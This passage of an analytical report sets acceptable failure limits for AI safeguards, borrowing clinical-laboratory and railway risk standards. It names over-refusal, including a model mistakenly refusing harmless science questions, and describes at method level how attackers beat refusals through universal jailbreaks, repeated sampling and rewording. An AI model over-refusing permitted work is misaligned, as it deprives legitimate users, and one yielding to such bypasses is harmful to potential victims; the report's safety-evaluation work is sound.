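The first three limits agree more closely than the evidence warrants. Righetti used data from the institute's survey, his five forecasters had taken part in it, and all eleven reviewers read a draft of his reasoning before giving their own figures. The definitions of an epidemic also differ, since Righetti counts only those that kill at least 10,000 people. The hundredfold range in the last row better reflects what is known. All four rows assume a model that greatly improves people's laboratory skills. The Active Site trial did not find such an improvement with the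 models of mid-2025.

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) criticised existing research as immature, often speculative and limited in its methods. The trial addresses part of that criticism, but it measured skill, and no experiment can measure how many people would use that skill to kill others.

### Estimates for cyberattacks

Cybercrime happens every day, so estimates of its harm can draw on some data. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, their attempts per year, the chance of success and the damage per success. The chance of success is the product of the chances of completing each step of the attack. Experts then estimated how these inputs would change if attackers had an AI model that could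 solve certain tasks from two public tests of hacking skill.

The researchers approached 43 experts, and nine agreed to take part. The nine experts estimated inputs for only one scenario, in which criminals lock the files of a small or medium-sized firm and demand a ransom. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five imaginary experts. In seven of the nine scenario models, the AI available in late 2025 increased the expected damage.

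The simulated experts are the weakest part of this work. In the ransom scenario, their probability estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average, but they gave much lower figures for quantities such as the number of attackers. The human estimates of the increase in total damage could be more than ten times as high as the simulated ones. In two of the other scenarios, the simulated experts' figures implied that AI reduced the damage, partly because their ranges were narrower than those in the baseline. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. They also left out improved defences and assumed that attackers have full access to the AI, which amounts to setting b at 1. They suggest adding the chance of getting past safeguards as a factor.

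*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) derives a limit on attackers' access to a model from the financial harm that access could cause. It starts from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, and calculates that public access to a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, from April 2026, would add $67.9 billion a year. To keep the addition below $1 billion, a figure taken from a Californian law, restrictions would have to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of what public release would give them (1 / 67.9).

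The 1.5% limit depends on inputs that the researchers mostly set themselves for illustration. Varying the $500 billion alone across its 90% range, from $100 billion to $1 trillion, moves the limit from 7.4% to 0.7%. About 73% of the added damage comes from phishing and other common crimes, where AI also helps defenders. If that help cancelled all the added damage from common crimes, the limit would rise to 5.5%. The law's $1 billion also refers to one incident, while the $67.9 billion is mostly the sum of many small crimes, so the result is closer to a limit on ordinary crime than on catastrophe.

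For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues concluded that they could not defend any number. There have been virtually no sophisticated attacks in modern times, so nobody can test a model's predictions against events. Their analysis shows why help with one step may matter little. An attacker has to complete several steps in a row, from planning to release. If the chance of completing the planning step is already 50%, perfect advice on planning can at most double the chance that the whole attack succeeds. If the chance of completing a laboratory step is 1%, removing that obstacle could make the whole attack a hundred times as likely to succeed. Most existing tests measure knowledge, which matters most at the planning step. The protection from the harder steps may be temporary, because AI design tools and automated laboratories are starting to make those steps easier.

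### Refusing plainly worded requests

A failure limit is easier to set for dangerous-capability refusal than for jailbreak resistance, because an evaluator can send a fixed set of plainly worded requests and count how many the model refuses. A more cautious model also refuses more harmless requests, so an outcome-based limit is the point at which further caution would do more harm than it prevents.

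Suppose 100 in every million requests are harmful, and the developer can choose between two settings:

| Setting | Harmful requests refused | Legitimate requests refused | Missing refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95 of 100 | 1,000 | 5% |
| Cautious | 99 of 100 | 10,000 | 1% |

The cautious setting stops four more harmful requests and refuses 9,000 more legitimate ones. It is worth using if failing to refuse a harmful request does more than 2,250 times as much harm as refusing a legitimate one (9,000 / 4). The same reasoning applies to the net benefit of a laboratory test.

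To apply it, the developer needs a cost for each error. If an over-refusal wastes $5 of somebody's time, the break-even cost of a missing refusal is $11,250. If one missing refusal in 100,000 leads to a catastrophe costing $1 billion, a missing refusal costs $10,000 on average, and the standard setting is slightly better. If one in 10,000 does, the average cost is $100,000, and the cautious setting is clearly better. The acceptable rate of missing refusals is therefore 5% in the first case and 1% in the second.

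The harm from over-refusal is easier to study than the chance of a catastrophe, but there is little evidence on it. Richter (2026), in *Model Capability Assessment and Safeguards for Biological Weaponization*, asked four AI models 73 harmless science and engineering questions, phrased as a novice might ask them. Claude Opus 4.5 gave the least complete answers and seemed to refuse some questions by mistake. Counting mistaken refusals is useful, but it doesn't measure the resulting harm. A developer could investigate that by asking a sample of the people its model had wrongly refused what they did next and how long it took.

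Some cases could cost much more than the $5 average. A student who gets no answer about cell membranes can open a textbook, but if the waterworks engineer from the earlier example cannot find out which pump controllers need a security update, the pumps may stay open to attack. Over-refusal can therefore increase the risk that refusals are meant to reduce. A single limit on over-refusal would not account for this, so it makes sense to set a stricter one for security and medical work.

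The value of a refusal also depends on what the attacker does afterwards. If half of the attackers the model refuses later succeed with a jailbreak, each refusal prevents only half as much harm, and the break-even ratio doubles from 2,250 to 4,500. Turning away thousands more legitimate users is hard to justify if attackers can easily get round the refusal.

### Jailbreaks and the attacker's time

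A limit for jailbreaks has to account for how long attackers keep trying. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how a developer could do this. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The paper's example concerns a hypothetical developer and novice attackers, who have little relevant experience and less than $30,000.

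The developer pays skilled testers to get answers to a set of harmful requests and records how many they obtain as the hours pass. Time lost to banned accounts is measured separately and added. Experts then estimate how many attacks novices would attempt each year, how long they would persist, and how their chance of success would grow with time, both with no AI and with an unprotected model. The safeguards delay the attacker's progress:

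chance of success with safeguards at time r/Q + E(r) = chance of success without safeguards at time r/Q

Here r is the number of requests the attacker has completed, Q is the number of requests an attacker would make per day to an unprotected model, and E(r) is the extra time spent evading the safeguards. The annual risk is the number of attempts times the average chance of success times the damage per success. The risk that the model adds is this annual risk minus the risk with no AI.

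Suppose an attack requires answers to 120 requests. With an unprotected model, an attacker can get two answers a day and finish in 60 days, and 30 out of 100 would-be attackers persist that long. If safeguards add three-quarters of a day to each request, the attack takes 150 days. Only five of the 100 persist that long, so the safeguards stop 25 of the 30.

Suppose instead that an attacker can find a universal jailbreak in ten days, after which the model answers everything. The project then takes 70 days, and 27 attackers persist to the end, so the safeguards stop only three. If the search took 5,000 failed prompts, the attack success rate over the whole project would be only 120 in 5,120, or 2.3%, even though 90% of the attackers who would have finished with an unprotected model still finish. A rate per prompt therefore can't substitute for the bypass probability. A limit on the time skilled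 testers need to obtain a full set of answers is a much closer substitute, and testers can measure that time on current models.

Clymer and colleagues call their version a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. They admit that some of its assumptions are false, but argue that a developer can choose each one so that it overstates the risk. The assumption that attackers gain nothing from making more than a fixed number of requests per day may not hold for someone with a new jailbreak, who could collect all 120 answers in an afternoon and study them later. The method also suits only slow projects, because the developer may have no time to react if a few answers are enough to cause great harm, as with some cyberattacks.

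### One jailbreak shared by many

The basic formula treats each attacker's chance of success as fixed, but that chance jumps for all attackers at once when someone posts a working jailbreak online.

The speed of a repair can matter more than the failure rate before release. Suppose the safeguards normally let 1% of attackers through, but a universal jailbreak is public for 14 days a year before the developer fixes it. If everyone who tries during those days gets through, the average over the year is about 4.8%. If the news also doubles the number of attackers in that time, the expected harm is the same as if about 8.6% of the usual number of attackers got through all year. Even with perfect safeguards for the rest of the year, a 1% limit would allow fewer than four days of exposure.

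Clymer and colleagues simulated such an event. In their example, risk passed the threshold three months after a universal jailbreak appeared, because novices needed time to make use of it. A developer who kept a promise to respond within a month would have acted in time. The three-month figure depends on illustrative inputs, and the simulation assumes that the jailbreak doesn't attract more attackers. But the method gives developers a second number to commit to, the longest time a known universal jailbreak may keep working.

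### The weakest model and the baseline

Attackers can also choose among models. Suppose five companies offer equally capable models, and four let 1% of attackers through while the fifth lets through 50%. If all the attackers go to the fifth, reducing the bypass probability at the other four from 1% to 0.1% would not stop any of them. According to Anterola and colleagues, Anthropic and Google DeepMind both acknowledge that the protection depends on what other developers do. Models with public weights add to the problem because users can remove their safeguards altogether.

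k also depends on what the model is compared with, because it reflects marginal risk. Companies use different baselines. OpenAI's threshold for biological and chemical threats compares a model's help with the tools available in 2021, while Google DeepMind's cybersecurity threshold uses a world without generative AI. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) found that several of the twelve companies they studied measure risk relative to competitors, and warned that this could weaken standards across the industry.

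In an invented example of this danger, an attack has a 1% chance of success with the tools of 2021, and five models released one after another each raise that chance by one percentage point. If the rule allows each new model to add one point to the chance of success with the tools already available, all five pass, and the chance ends up at 6%. If the rule allows a rise of only one point above the 2021 level, the second model fails because it brings the total rise to two points.

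Two equally capable models on sale at the same time create a similar problem. Each company can truthfully say that withdrawing its own model would prevent no attacks, because attackers would use the other one. Each model then has a marginal risk of zero, even though withdrawing both would prevent attacks.

A company deciding whether to release a model can fairly compare it with current rivals, because if an equivalent is freely available, withholding the model deprives legitimate users of it and stops few attackers. But an industry-wide limit, like the severity scale for jailbreaks, needs a dated baseline instead. Companies would also have to divide the tolerated risk among themselves. If society accepts a risk of 1 in 10,000 per year from AI as a whole, the limit for each of five equally risky models is 1 in 50,000 per year.

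At present there is seldom a tolerance to share. Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve companies' safety frameworks on how well they define the risk they are willing to accept, and none reached 25%. Most thresholds relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them.

### What an uncertain model can still do

A risk model that can't produce a reliable limit may still show which of two safeguards is better. If both face the same attackers, N and k are the same for each and cancel out, so halving the bypass probability halves the risk whether there are ten attackers or 1,000. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) lists the ranking of risk-reduction measures among the established uses of risk management. Ranking needs much less data than setting an absolute limit.

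The ranking is less reliable when safeguards differ in whom they stop. Suppose there are 90 novices and ten experts. Safeguard A stops 90% of the novices and 20% of the experts, while Safeguard B stops 60% of each group. If everyone who gets through is equally likely to cause a catastrophe, A is better, because it lets 17 people through and B lets through 40. If an expert is 1,000 times as likely as a novice to cause one, B is better, because it lets through four experts instead of eight. The ranking changes when an expert is about seven times as likely as a novice to cause a catastrophe, so the developer only needs to know whether the true ratio is above or below that, not either group's exact chance.

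The models can also show where better evidence would help most, although they do not always single out one input. Murray and colleagues found that their four main factors contributed about equally to the uncertainty. Righetti's results were more informative. Expected deaths stayed below 10,000 a year when graduates' success in the laboratory was raised to 10%, and below 33,000 when their willingness to attack was raised to one per million. When both were raised, expected deaths exceeded 100,000 a year. A developer who tests only whether AI improves laboratory skills could therefore badly underestimate the risk if more people also attempt attacks because they have become easier.

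Researchers can at least measure laboratory skill again. Parry and colleagues asked their forecasters to imagine a repeat of the novice trial with newer models, in which 25% of the AI group and 5% of the internet group succeeded. In this scenario, the median forecast probability of a major outbreak rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. A real result like that would be a reason to tighten the bypass limit, even if nobody could say exactly what the limit should be.

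## Limits based on natural variation

Setting a limit based on outcomes requires an estimate of the harm that errors do, and for catastrophic misuse such estimates can differ by a factor of 100. Setting one based on natural variation, which is Model 2 in the Milan scheme, requires no such estimate, only that a test's error be small compared with natural biological variation. If a patient's calcium varies by 2% from week to week, the doctor has to allow for that whichever analyser the laboratory uses.

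### Half the within-subject variation

If CV_I is the within-subject variation and CV_A is the analyser's imprecision, their squares add up, so the total scatter in one person's results is

total scatter = √(CV_I² + CV_A²)

The usual rule is that imprecision should be at most half the within-subject variation:

CV_A ≤ 0.5 × CV_I

At that limit, the analyser's variation is half the within-subject variation (CV_I), so the total scatter is √(1 + 0.25) × CV_I, about 12% more than the within-subject variation alone. An analyser as variable as the patient would add 41%.

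A College of American Pathologists conference adopted this rule in 1976 for tests on individual patients (Sandberg, Coskun and colleagues, 2024, *Analytical performance specifications based on biological variation data*). For screening, which picks individuals out of a population, the conference allowed more imprecision, up to half of the within-subject and between-subject variation combined.

The rule can also show when a more precise analyser is pointless. Jones and colleagues give triglycerides, a type of blood fat, as an example. Their within-subject variation is 19.7%. Tests across one country had a CV below 3.5%, which adds less than 2% to the total scatter. Even a perfect analyser would leave the scatter at 19.7%, whereas averaging two samples from the patient would cut it to about 14%. Jones and colleagues therefore doubt any outcome study that calls for a more precise triglyceride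 test.

### Bias, total error and the calcium example

The standard formula for bias uses both kinds of biological variation, with CV_G for the between-subject part:

bias ≤ 0.25 × √(CV_I² + CV_G²)

The limit on bias was meant to let laboratories in one region share a reference interval, which normally leaves 2.5% of healthy people above its upper limit and 2.5% below its lower one. A bias shifts everyone's results in the same direction. If results follow a bell curve, the largest upward bias allowed raises the share of healthy people above the upper limit from 2.5% to about 4.4%.

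A third formula adds the two limits to give the total allowable error of a single result:

total allowable error = 1.65 × (0.5 × CV_I) + 0.25 × √(CV_I² + CV_G²)

The factor of 1.65 appears because 95% of random errors in a bell curve fall below 1.65 standard deviations.

For total calcium in blood, a European database of biological variation gives a within-subject variation of 1.8% and a between-subject variation of 2.7%. The limits are then:

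- imprecision: 0.5 × 1.8 = 0.9%;
- bias: 0.25 × √(1.8² + 2.7²) = 0.25 × 3.24 = 0.8%;
- total error: 1.65 × 0.9 + 0.8 = 2.3%.

If a patient's true calcium is 2.40 mmol/L, a single result should therefore be between about 2.34 and 2.46. These limits are labelled "desirable" in the database. The "optimal" limits are half as large (0.5%, 0.4% and 1.1%), and the "minimum" limits are one and a half times as large (1.4%, 1.2% and 3.4%).

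### The objections of laboratory scientists

There is no biological reason to choose 12% extra scatter. A factor of 0.25 would add 3%, and 0.75 would add 25%. Sandberg and colleagues suspect that the profession settled on 0.5 because it was a "nice and easy" number. In *Analytical performance specifications in clinical chemistry*, Oosterhuis (2017) explains that Callum Fraser introduced the three levels because the formulas gave unrealistic limits for substances that the body controls tightly.

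The bias formula also contains a value judgement that its users may not notice. Gowans and colleagues, who proposed it in 1988, accepted that up to 4.6% of healthy people could fall outside each reference limit instead of 2.5%. They took the 4.6% from the statistical uncertainty of reference limits estimated from 120 people. Sandberg and colleagues call this an expert opinion and consider the formula closer to Model 1b, the indirect outcome-based route. In effect, the formula sets an acceptable misclassification rate without accounting for what happens to the extra people whose results look abnormal.

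The total error formula adds two maximums that cannot apply together. The bias limit assumes an analyser with no imprecision, and an analyser that uses up its whole allowance for imprecision has no room left for bias. An older formula by Eugene Harris avoids this by requiring that

√(CV_A² + bias²) ≤ 0.5 × CV_I

For calcium, a laboratory with a bias of 0.8% could then have an imprecision of only about 0.4%, not 0.9%.

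Fraser helped to devise the total error formula but now considers such concepts outdated. He told Sandberg and colleagues that he was particularly concerned about between-subject variation, which depends on the population studied. For calcium, the 95% confidence interval for between-subject variation runs from 1.1% to 5.0%, so the bias limit could be anywhere from 0.5% to 1.3%. Fraser thinks laboratories should eliminate bias instead of setting an allowance for it.

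Sodium is the hardest case for this approach because the body keeps it so steady that most routine tests can't meet even the minimum limit. Oosterhuis, Coskun and colleagues (2023) point out in *Performance specifications for sodium should not be based on biological variation* that the test still clearly meets a clinical need. They suggest an outcome-based limit for sodium and perhaps for other tightly controlled substances. Jones and colleagues are more open to the idea that a better sodium test would help patients, but they want clinical studies to show it.

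Oosterhuis and colleagues have the stronger case. Sodium levels are steady because the body regulates them well, but that does not determine how much measurement error a doctor can tolerate. A patient with dangerously low sodium may be 20 mmol/L below normal, and a doctor would still see this if the analyser were off by 1 mmol/L.

### One criterion, two sets of limits

If the bias formula implies an acceptable misclassification rate, an outcome-based simulation with the same rate ought to give the same limit. Researchers tested this in 2025 with data from a large American health survey. They selected 879 apparently healthy adults, added bias to their results for 14 common blood tests, and recorded how much bias reclassified 1.9% of the results. That figure is the increase the formula allows, from 2.5% to 4.4%. The limits often disagreed:

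| Test | Bias limit from the formula | Simulation, lower reference limit | Simulation, upper reference limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calcium | 0.8% | −0.2% | +0.2% |
| Potassium | 1.6% | −2.5% | +0.4% |
| Albumin | 1.2% | −1.1% | +0.2% |
| Aspartate aminotransferase (a liver enzyme) | 5.3% | −7.9% | +9.4% |

For calcium, the simulated limit was a quarter of the formula's, while for the liver enzyme it was looser than the formula's in both directions. The researchers think this may be because the formula assumes an ideal bell curve with no analytical error, whereas real results include such error and are often lopsided. They offered their figures only as an illustration, but because the simulated limits were tighter for one test and looser for the other, no single correction factor would make the formula match them.

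### A model's variation across runs and questions

The most obvious counterpart to biological variation in AI is the model's own inconsistency. Most models choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get a correct answer on Monday and an invented one on Tuesday. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, divides the variance of test scores into two parts:

total variance = variance between questions + variance from rerunning each question

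Rerunning a question is like taking another blood sample from the same patient. Suppose a model answers two questions many times and fails half the time overall. If it fails on half the runs of each question, all the variance comes from rerunning. If it always fails on one question and never on the other, all the variance comes from the difference between the questions. A user can expose the first kind of failure by asking the same question again, but not the second.

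The laboratory rule can then be applied to a test of the model. Suppose a medical chatbot hallucinates in 2% of its answers on average, and the rate varies between contexts, such as different clinics, with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. Half of that is 0.5 points. The standard error of the measured rate, meaning the scatter that chance would produce if somebody repeated the test, should therefore be at most 0.5 points. For n independent trials and a failure rate p,

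standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

so the number of trials needed is

n = p × (1 − p) / (standard error)² = 0.02 × 0.98 / 0.005² = 784

With 784 trials in each clinic, the measured rates would scatter by 1.12 points instead of 1, the same 12% increase as in the laboratory.

This calculation limits the noise of the evaluation, not the model's failure rate. If the chatbot hallucinated in 20% of its answers, with the same 1-point variation, an evaluator could meet the rule by running 6,400 trials, without lowering that rate.

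The rule also cannot be applied to the failures themselves. A patient's calcium fluctuates whether or not anyone measures it, so a doctor can reasonably ignore an analyser error that is small by comparison. An AI model's inconsistency comes from the model itself, so tolerating its failures because they are small compared with that inconsistency would be like excusing an analyser's errors because the analyser is erratic. It would also reward developers for making models less consistent, which they can do by raising the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses words.

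### Grader noise as the larger problem

The half rule is a useful limit on evaluation noise, and current safety tests may be far from meeting it. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) analysed 141 responses to prompts from a safety benchmark. Four models wrote the responses, and three others graded them. Differences between graders, including their disagreements over particular responses and prompt wordings, accounted for 73% of the variance in the average score. Rerunning the graders and rewording their prompts each contributed less than 0.5% on its own.

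Even if all of the other 27% counted as natural variation, the standard deviation of the graders' noise would be about 1.6 times that of the natural variation (√(73/27)), while the laboratory rule allows at most 0.5 times. Messing also found that conventional standard errors, which ignore the choice of grader, were 53% to 70% too small in his safety example and in another on political ideology.

The instructions to a single grader can matter just as much. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026), one model graded six others on 400 harmful requests, and the measured rate of harmful responses varied by up to 24.2 points depending on the grader's instructions. Rewording the instructions without changing their meaning moved the rate by up to 20.1 points.

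*Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) shows that disagreement between graders adds an error that extra questions cannot reduce. In the chatbot example, suppose the choice of grader adds a standard deviation of 0.4 points. That leaves √(0.5² − 0.4²), or 0.3 points, for sampling error, which raises the number of trials needed from 784 to about 2,180. If the grader adds 0.5 points or more, no number of trials is enough. Using several graders works better. Messing estimated that three graders and three prompt wordings would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Adding more wordings and repeated runs would raise the cost to 120 times that of the single-grader test but reduce the error by only another 5%.

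### Which variation to measure

The half rule gives different limits depending on what the evaluator varies. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) tested models that score how well a robot is carrying out an instruction. The scores had an average standard deviation of 0.09 when the researchers repeated the same query ten times, and 0.52 when they reworded the instruction. An evaluator using the first figure could allow noise of up to 0.045, while one using the second could allow up to 0.26, almost six times as much.

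For hallucination, rewording is the more relevant kind of variation, because users phrase the same question in many ways. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) recommends reporting how often a model is right under every wording, on average across wordings, and under at least one wording. Two models can both be right 90% of the time on average while one is wrong under every wording of a tenth of the questions and the other is wrong under some wordings of every question.

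The size of this variation is hard to estimate. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), models gave more distinct answers to a question as the number of paraphrases increased. An estimate from five wordings may therefore be too low. Laboratories face a similar problem with the interval between samples, and the European database deals with it by combining only studies of similar design. AI evaluators could likewise agree on a standard set of paraphrases.

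### How much refusals vary

Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four small open models, 20 times each, at four temperatures. A grader classified every response as refusal, partial help or full help. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests received more than one classification. Even at a temperature of zero, which should make a model repeat the same response, 5% to 12% of the requests received more than one.

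Some of this variation came from the grader. At a temperature of zero, one model gave exactly the same text all five times for 154 requests, but the grader's verdicts were mixed for nine of them. Counting partial help as refusal also lowered the average share of requests with changing verdicts from 24.9% to 11.4%.

The instability was concentrated in certain subjects. Larsen classed 89% of the requests for copyrighted text as unstable, but none of those about self-harm. A single figure for a model's natural variation would therefore be far too high for some requests and too low for others. The models had only 7 to 12 billion parameters, so larger ones may behave differently.

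A model's overall refusal rate can be steadier than its individual decisions. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), repeated runs at a temperature of zero changed 1.0% to 4.3% of the verdicts, but changes in opposite directions nearly cancelled out. This is more reassuring for someone comparing two models' averages than for someone who needs to know whether a model will refuse a particular request.

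Larger models can be extremely consistent when a request is plainly harmful. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) put 15 requests about making biological agents more harmful to 19 models, five times each. Seven models refused all 75 times. With no observed variation, the half rule would permit no measurement noise. Eliminating that noise would take an infinite number of trials. As with sodium, tighter control makes the limit harder to meet.

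The same benchmark included 141 research questions about proteins, some harmless and some with potential for misuse. The models' refusal rates on these questions ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. In a smaller test with five models, the researchers changed the general instructions that came before each question. The refusal rates of the two Anthropic models changed by at most 6.7 percentage points, while those of the other three changed by between 26.7 and 86.7 points. Nearly all of the Anthropic models' refusals carried the same reason code, which Weidener and colleagues take as a sign of a few standard refusal messages rather than case-by-case reasoning. Much of the variation between models thus reflects companies' choices rather than natural variation.

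### A limit on drift between versions

The bias formula is reasonable for failure rates only as a limit on how much they may change when a developer updates a model. Suppose the chatbot's 2% hallucination rate varies by 0.5 percentage points from week to week and by 1 point between clinics. The formula would allow the rate to rise by a quarter of the combined variation, which is 0.25 × √(0.5² + 1²), or 0.28 points, so the new version could hallucinate in up to 2.28% of its answers. Few users would notice a rise that small among the fluctuations they already experience.

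This works only if the old version was acceptable and evaluators compare each update with the same fixed version. Otherwise, ten updates that each add 0.28 points would raise the rate from 2% to 4.8%. The limit is also hard to enforce, because an evaluator would need more than 30,000 trials of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 2% to 2.28%.

### No set point under attack

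Model 2 assumes that a quantity fluctuates around a set point. When blood calcium falls, hormones bring it back up, so last month's average is a good guide to next month's. Oosterhuis therefore reserves the model for measurands in a steady state.

A hallucination rate can have something like a set point. Doctors who ask about drug doses this month will probably ask similar questions next month, and they are not trying to find questions that the model gets wrong. As long as the developer does not change the model, the rate should stay roughly the same.

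A jailbreak rate is different because attackers choose the inputs. Suppose there are 1,000 ways to word a forbidden request and ten of them always work. Attackers who pick at random succeed 1% of the time, but that rate depends as much on their not knowing which wordings work as on the model. Once somebody posts a working version online, nearly every attempt succeeds, and the rate does not come back down until the developer intervenes.

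Random variation also helps attackers, who can repeat a request until it works. Larsen looked at the 454 cases in which a model had fully complied with a request at least once in 20 tries. In half of them, an attacker would need about two tries or fewer on average. Attackers can also reword a request. In Heverin (2026), *Prompt Injection Evaluations*, two older OpenAI models refused about 95% of reworded requests, but roughly 30% of the original requests succeeded in at least one of 25 rewordings.

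An evaluator can create a stable failure rate by testing every model on the same fixed list of attacks. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) offers methods for separating the sources of variation in such a test. NIST, the American standards institute that published it, distinguishes accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from accuracy on the wider set of similar questions. The second figure is close to what a buyer wants to know about hallucination, but neither is close for jailbreaks, because attackers search that wider set for the weakest point rather than sampling from it.

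Even without attackers, a single set point for a model's overall safety may not exist. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, ran more than 60,000 evaluations of six models on four safety benchmarks. Switching questions from multiple choice to open-ended changed scores by about 5 to 20 points, partly because the two formats need different scoring methods. Software that split each task into parts made Claude Opus 4.6 score 16.8 points worse on a test of flattery and Llama 4 score 18.8 points better. A combined safety score had a reliability of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1 (confidence interval 0 to 0.88). Gringras concludes that nobody should decide whether to release a model based on such a score.

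### Human error as the background

Human error is a better counterpart to biological variation, because it exists whether or not anybody uses an AI model. Patients already face a risk from doctors' mistakes, and that risk varies from doctor to doctor and, for the same doctor, from day to day.

Suppose doctors who search medical records by hand get 4% of answers wrong on average. The error rate varies between doctors with a standard deviation of 2 points, and each doctor's own rate varies from day to day with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. Under the bias formula, an AI tool's error rate could exceed the doctors' average by a quarter of the combined variation, which is 0.25 × √(2² + 1.5²), or about 0.6 points. The tool could therefore be wrong in up to 4.6% of its answers, since switching to it would change a patient's risk by much less than switching doctors does.

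This is the closest that Model 2 comes to a real limit on an AI model's failures, but it has a serious weakness because differences between doctors partly cancel out across a hospital, while a tool's higher error rate applies to every patient. With a million questions a year, an increase of 0.6 percentage points means 6,000 more wrong answers. A hospital could reasonably refuse any increase and set the limit at 4%, the human average, but that limit would not be based on variation.

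Good human baselines are also scarce. In the Finnish study of breast cancer records, the oncologist's two sets of answers differed on about one question in eight. If each question had one right answer, at least one answer in each differing pair was wrong, which implies an average error rate of at least 6%. The best model's 2.9% error rate isn't comparable because it excludes those questions. A fair comparison would give the oncologist and the model the same questions and have other experts settle the disputed ones.

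The types of error also matter. A tired doctor may overlook a penicillin allergy but is unlikely to invent one, whereas a model may do both. A doctor and a model with the same error rate can therefore cause different amounts of harm, so a human baseline should include a separate count of serious errors.

For dangerous requests, the human counterpart might be a chemical supplier deciding whether to serve a suspicious customer. Researchers could measure suppliers' failure rate by sending test buyers. Suppose suppliers wrongly serve 5% of them. An AI model with the same rate would be far more dangerous, because a buyer can visit only a few suppliers before someone becomes suspicious, while a model's user can send 50 differently worded requests in an hour. If each request has an independent 5% chance of success, at least one will succeed about 92% of the time.

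Jailbreaks resemble the tricks that fraudsters use on bank staff, but a fraudster who fools one clerk has to start again with the next, while a jailbreak that works on one copy of a model generally works on all of them. A human baseline could still be useful if it measured the outcome of a whole attack, such as the share of determined fraudsters who get what they want from a bank within a month.

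### Background risk and the railway criterion

The European railway standard EN 50126 describes a rule, called minimum endogenous mortality, that compares the danger of a new transport system with the dangers of ordinary life. The rule starts from the death rate of children aged 5 to 15, the age group least likely to die, which it takes to be about 2 in 10,000 per year. A new system should not noticeably increase that rate. In practice, it may add at most 1 death per 100,000 people per year, one-twentieth of the background rate. A common explanation for the fraction is that a person may be exposed to about 20 such systems.

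The railway rule uses the same logic as the laboratory rule, that an addition is tolerable if it is small compared with what already exists. Its fraction of one-twentieth is also as much a convention as the laboratory rule's one-half. But because the railway rule uses actual deaths, it can supply the amount of harm to accept, which the outcome-based route lacks.

For hallucination, suppose a person asks a chatbot 100 health questions a year. If the acceptable added risk of death is 1 in 100,000 per year, the acceptable risk per answer is 1 in 10 million. If one false answer in 10,000 leads to a death, the limit on the hallucination rate is 0.1%. Background risk can set the acceptable risk of death in place of a survey or committee, but a study of how people use the answers is still needed to estimate how often false ones lead to a death.

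The rule also doesn't count benefits, so a chatbot that caused 2 deaths per 100,000 users and prevented 20 would fail it. A healthy ten-year-old's background risk is an odd standard for a tool whose users are mostly ill. A hospital could instead compare the added risk with its own patients' background risk, but this would permit more deaths from error among the sickest patients, which few people would defend.

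The railway figure gives an absurd result when applied to catastrophes. An added risk of 1 in 100,000 per year for each of 8 billion people comes to 80,000 expected deaths a year. The standard sets stricter limits for accidents that could kill more than about 100 people at once.

The background risk of the same kind of catastrophe is a more sensible comparison. Righetti puts the annual risk of an epidemic without AI at 0.15%, and one-twentieth of that is 0.0075%, or about 1 in 13,000 per year. He estimates that an unprotected model would add 0.9 percentage points, so safeguards could let through at most 0.8% of attackers (0.0075 / 0.9). That limit applies to jailbreaks and missing refusals together, since either can give an attacker the same help.

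This derivation gives a reason for the tolerance, which was made up in the earlier example, but it is no more precise. Using the middle half of the forecasters' first estimates (0.005% to 1%) as the background would give bypass limits from about 0.03% to 5.6%.

This background also differs morally from the fluctuation of calcium, because governments are trying to prevent engineered epidemics. A limit tied to the current risk would become looser if they did badly. As with marginal risk, the comparison needs a dated baseline that excludes any risk other AI models have already added.

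### The proof that some models must hallucinate

The last candidate is a theoretical minimum. Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala argued in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2024) that some hallucination follows from the statistics of learning, even if the training text contains no mistakes. If so, an acceptable rate could perhaps start from this unavoidable portion.

The argument concerns arbitrary facts, such as the birthday of a little-known person, which a model cannot work out from other facts. Some appear in the training text many times, some once and some never. A statistical method that goes back to Alan Turing and I. J. Good estimates the share of unseen facts from the share that appear exactly once. If 20% of the birthdays mentioned in a large body of text appear only once, about 20% of the birthdays in further text of the same kind will be new.

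A calibrated model, in this context, is one whose probabilities match the frequencies in its training text. Such a model has to give new birthdays about as much probability as they really have, but it cannot know which of the many possible dates is right for each person. Most of the new birthdays it produces will therefore be false. Leaving out some small terms, the result is

hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen exactly once − miscalibration

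With 20% of facts seen once and perfect calibration, the model would hallucinate on roughly 20% of such statements.

The proof is sound, but it does not set a minimum for the products that people use. It applies to a model that has only learned to imitate text, before it is trained to answer questions. That later training can make the model less calibrated in this sense and can teach it to say "I don't know". In their later work on abstention, Kalai and colleagues made the same point with the example of a program that never hallucinates because it answers from a fixed list of known facts and abstains on everything else.

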